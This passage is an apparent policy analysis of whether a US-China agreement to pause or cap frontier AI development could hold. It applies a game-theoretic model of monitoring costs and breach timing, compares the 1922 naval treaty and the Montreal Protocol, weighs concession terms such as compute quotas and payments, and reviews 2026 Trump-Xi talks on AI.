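Greater danger doesn't always make an agreement easier to keep, either. In Gan's main simulation, an open race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so the victim of an early breach would rather stay paused than resume development. Its threat to respond isn't credible until safety research has made a race less dangerous. At the original monitoring cost, cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

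### Whether Plan A could last five years

Plan A's later pause would last about five years, more than three times as long as Gan's main example allows. But Plan A would limit compute growth to roughly one doubling a year, while Gan assumes two. At the slower rate, cooperation would probably last around three years for the same monitoring cost, which is still too short.

Plan A would also make monitoring easier by opening each country's research to the other. The blog Planned Obsolescence explains that outsiders could look at what a laboratory was doing instead of guessing in advance which information to request. Placing new data centers where a rival could destroy them would let that rival respond faster and more forcefully than it could by restarting a research program.

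But openness would bring the two countries closer in AI capability, which would make cheating more effective. If they were equally capable, any secret progress would put the cheat ahead at once. Gan finds that if a breach became decisive after the equivalent of six months of full-speed progress, no affordable agreement could start. If a breach became decisive only after the equivalent of 12 months, cooperation could hold for 12.4 months. Plan A would also pause at a more advanced level of AI than Gan's example, when AI could help a secret project much more. Plan A could therefore last its five years only if monitoring were far cheaper, or compute grew far more slowly, than in Gan's example.

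### The naval ratios of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty shows that a proud country can accept an inferior position for a time. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers in a ratio of 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000.

Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American total but accepted 60, partly because the alternative, an open race, was worth little to it in the terms of Gan's game. Its navy was consuming nearly a third of the government's budget, and American shipyards could easily outbuild Japan's. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, which would give Japan's smaller fleet an advantage near home.

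The treaty stopped a battleship race, but it left the total tonnage of cruisers and submarines unlimited, so the navies put more effort into those. A second treaty in 1930 restricted them too, and many Japanese officers came to see the ratios as a humiliation. Japan demanded equality, gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and was free of the limits at the end of 1936. The next year it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

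A compute ratio could become a similar grievance. But battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign governments could watch, and the treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal, so Japan's rivals had time to respond. A secret AI program might leave other countries only months to respond, and better software can make the same chips far more useful without any visible change.

### How the ozone treaty paid countries to join

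The Montreal Protocol of 1987 handled unequal stakes by giving poorer countries more time and money. It phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members agreed to a fund that would pay their added cost of switching. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion.

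Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out risked losing its supplies and its export markets. Each new member made staying out less attractive. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett, who argues that environmental treaties work when their terms make it worthwhile for each country to join and comply.

Scher and colleagues would use similar incentives to get other countries to join a halt on superintelligence, offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This might work on a country that buys its chips abroad, but it would be much harder with the United States or China, because no larger group of suppliers could exclude either one.

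The ozone treaty's task was also easier because companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals at a modest cost, and giving up CFCs did not leave any country vulnerable to a rival. No known substitute for more capable AI offers the same economic and military benefits.

Detecting cheating was also less urgent. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and later research traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell, and the ozone layer continued to recover. If a secret AI program went undiscovered for more than five years, it could be too late to enforce the agreement.

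### Four kinds of terms for AI

Negotiators could combine limits on compute with concessions that make those limits easier to accept.

| Term | Who gains | Who pays | How it could break down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute quotas | The country whose rival has to stop building sooner | Chip makers and the country with the tighter quota | Hidden chips or better algorithms |
| Shared access to models | The follower and countries without frontier AI | The leading laboratories and the United States | Secret development from a shared starting point |
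| Payments | The country that gives up more under the deal | Taxpayers or companies in the other country | A later government stops paying |
| Continued adoption | Users, cloud companies and chip makers | Inspectors have more data centers to watch | A country secretly uses the same chips for training |

A quota at today's ratio of about nine to one would preserve the American lead in compute. Freezing the totals would also stop the response window from shrinking as chips accumulate. But China would have to accept a far worse position than Japan did in 1922. A larger Chinese quota would be fairer, but it would let China catch up sooner if it broke the agreement. In Gan's cases, a follower with about 18 percent of the leader's compute needs 7.6 months to catch up, just above the minimum response window, while a follower with half needs 6.0 months, which is below it.

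Japan's 60 percent would therefore be too high for that agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, the minimum window would fall to 3.45 months, less than the 4.4 months that even a follower with equal compute would need to catch up from six months behind. Better inspection could let Washington offer Beijing a larger quota. These cases assume that the follower copies less as its own research grows and that algorithms stay fixed during the pause. If algorithms kept improving, negotiators would have to tighten the quotas.

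Sharing research would give China the largest immediate gain. Planned Obsolescence, which supports Plan A's openness, acknowledges that Washington would have to give up "a huge chunk of its geopolitical lead" and adds that the plan's limits on compute would probably shrink that lead further. The author, who works at METR, expects governments to settle for a weaker arrangement based on outside auditors.

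The United States could make a smaller concession by letting China use American models without sharing the research behind them. Chinese hospitals and factories could benefit, and American companies could charge for access. But Chinese laboratories could still train on the models' answers. Beijing would probably give the offer little weight, because Washington could cut off access overnight in a dispute.

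Payments could help if one country would do much better than the other in an open race. In Gan's game, cooperation falls to 2.9 months when the leader would get 60 percent of control in such a race, because the follower gains less from the agreement and is more tempted to break it. If the leader promised the follower a payment worth 0.4, due at the end and only if the follower had complied, cooperation could last about 18 months by the same formulas. The leader would give up roughly a quarter of its gain from the agreement.

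Congress seems unlikely to send China cash for slowing down, so the United States would more likely offer lower tariffs or looser chip controls. Chip licenses may be worth less than they seem. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China would also have to believe that the United States would deliver any future concessions it promised. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

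Continued adoption is the easiest concession because both countries want it. Scher and colleagues would permit it by having inspectors distinguish between running models and training new ones. But if adoption requires more data centers, the added compute would make a later breach faster. A country could reduce that danger by putting new chips only in data centers that inspectors can monitor continuously, or by getting more work from the chips it already has.

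The two countries could also trade concessions on these terms. China might accept a smaller compute quota in return for access to American models, while the United States might accept a larger Chinese quota in return for better inspections. Either trade would be much harder if one country had to make its concession years before the other.

### What the talks have settled

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but they have not agreed to slow development. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) says the next exchange was due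 in November and that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has made clear which incidents would justify using the AI safety channel or what each would have to disclose. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough, but that analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists Taiwan and competition over technology among the unresolved questions.

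The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement would restrict how armed forces use AI, but not how capable AI becomes, so neither country would lose much of its relative position. That may be why it was easier to agree on than a limit on training or chips.

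BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broad understanding on safety but no specific rules. It adds that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it. Any treaty to limit superintelligence would need a definition. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes a wider disagreement about international rules.

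Chips remain the most obvious obstacle. The Commerce Department tightened its controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls continue. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this is unlikely to offer China a larger compute quota or access to its best research.

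The incident channel could still help a later agreement by speeding up communication after a suspected breach. In Gan's example, each month that the victim of a breach needs to restart its program shortens cooperation by about four months. But the two countries would first need a limit to enforce and inspectors who could detect a violation, and the talks have produced neither. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
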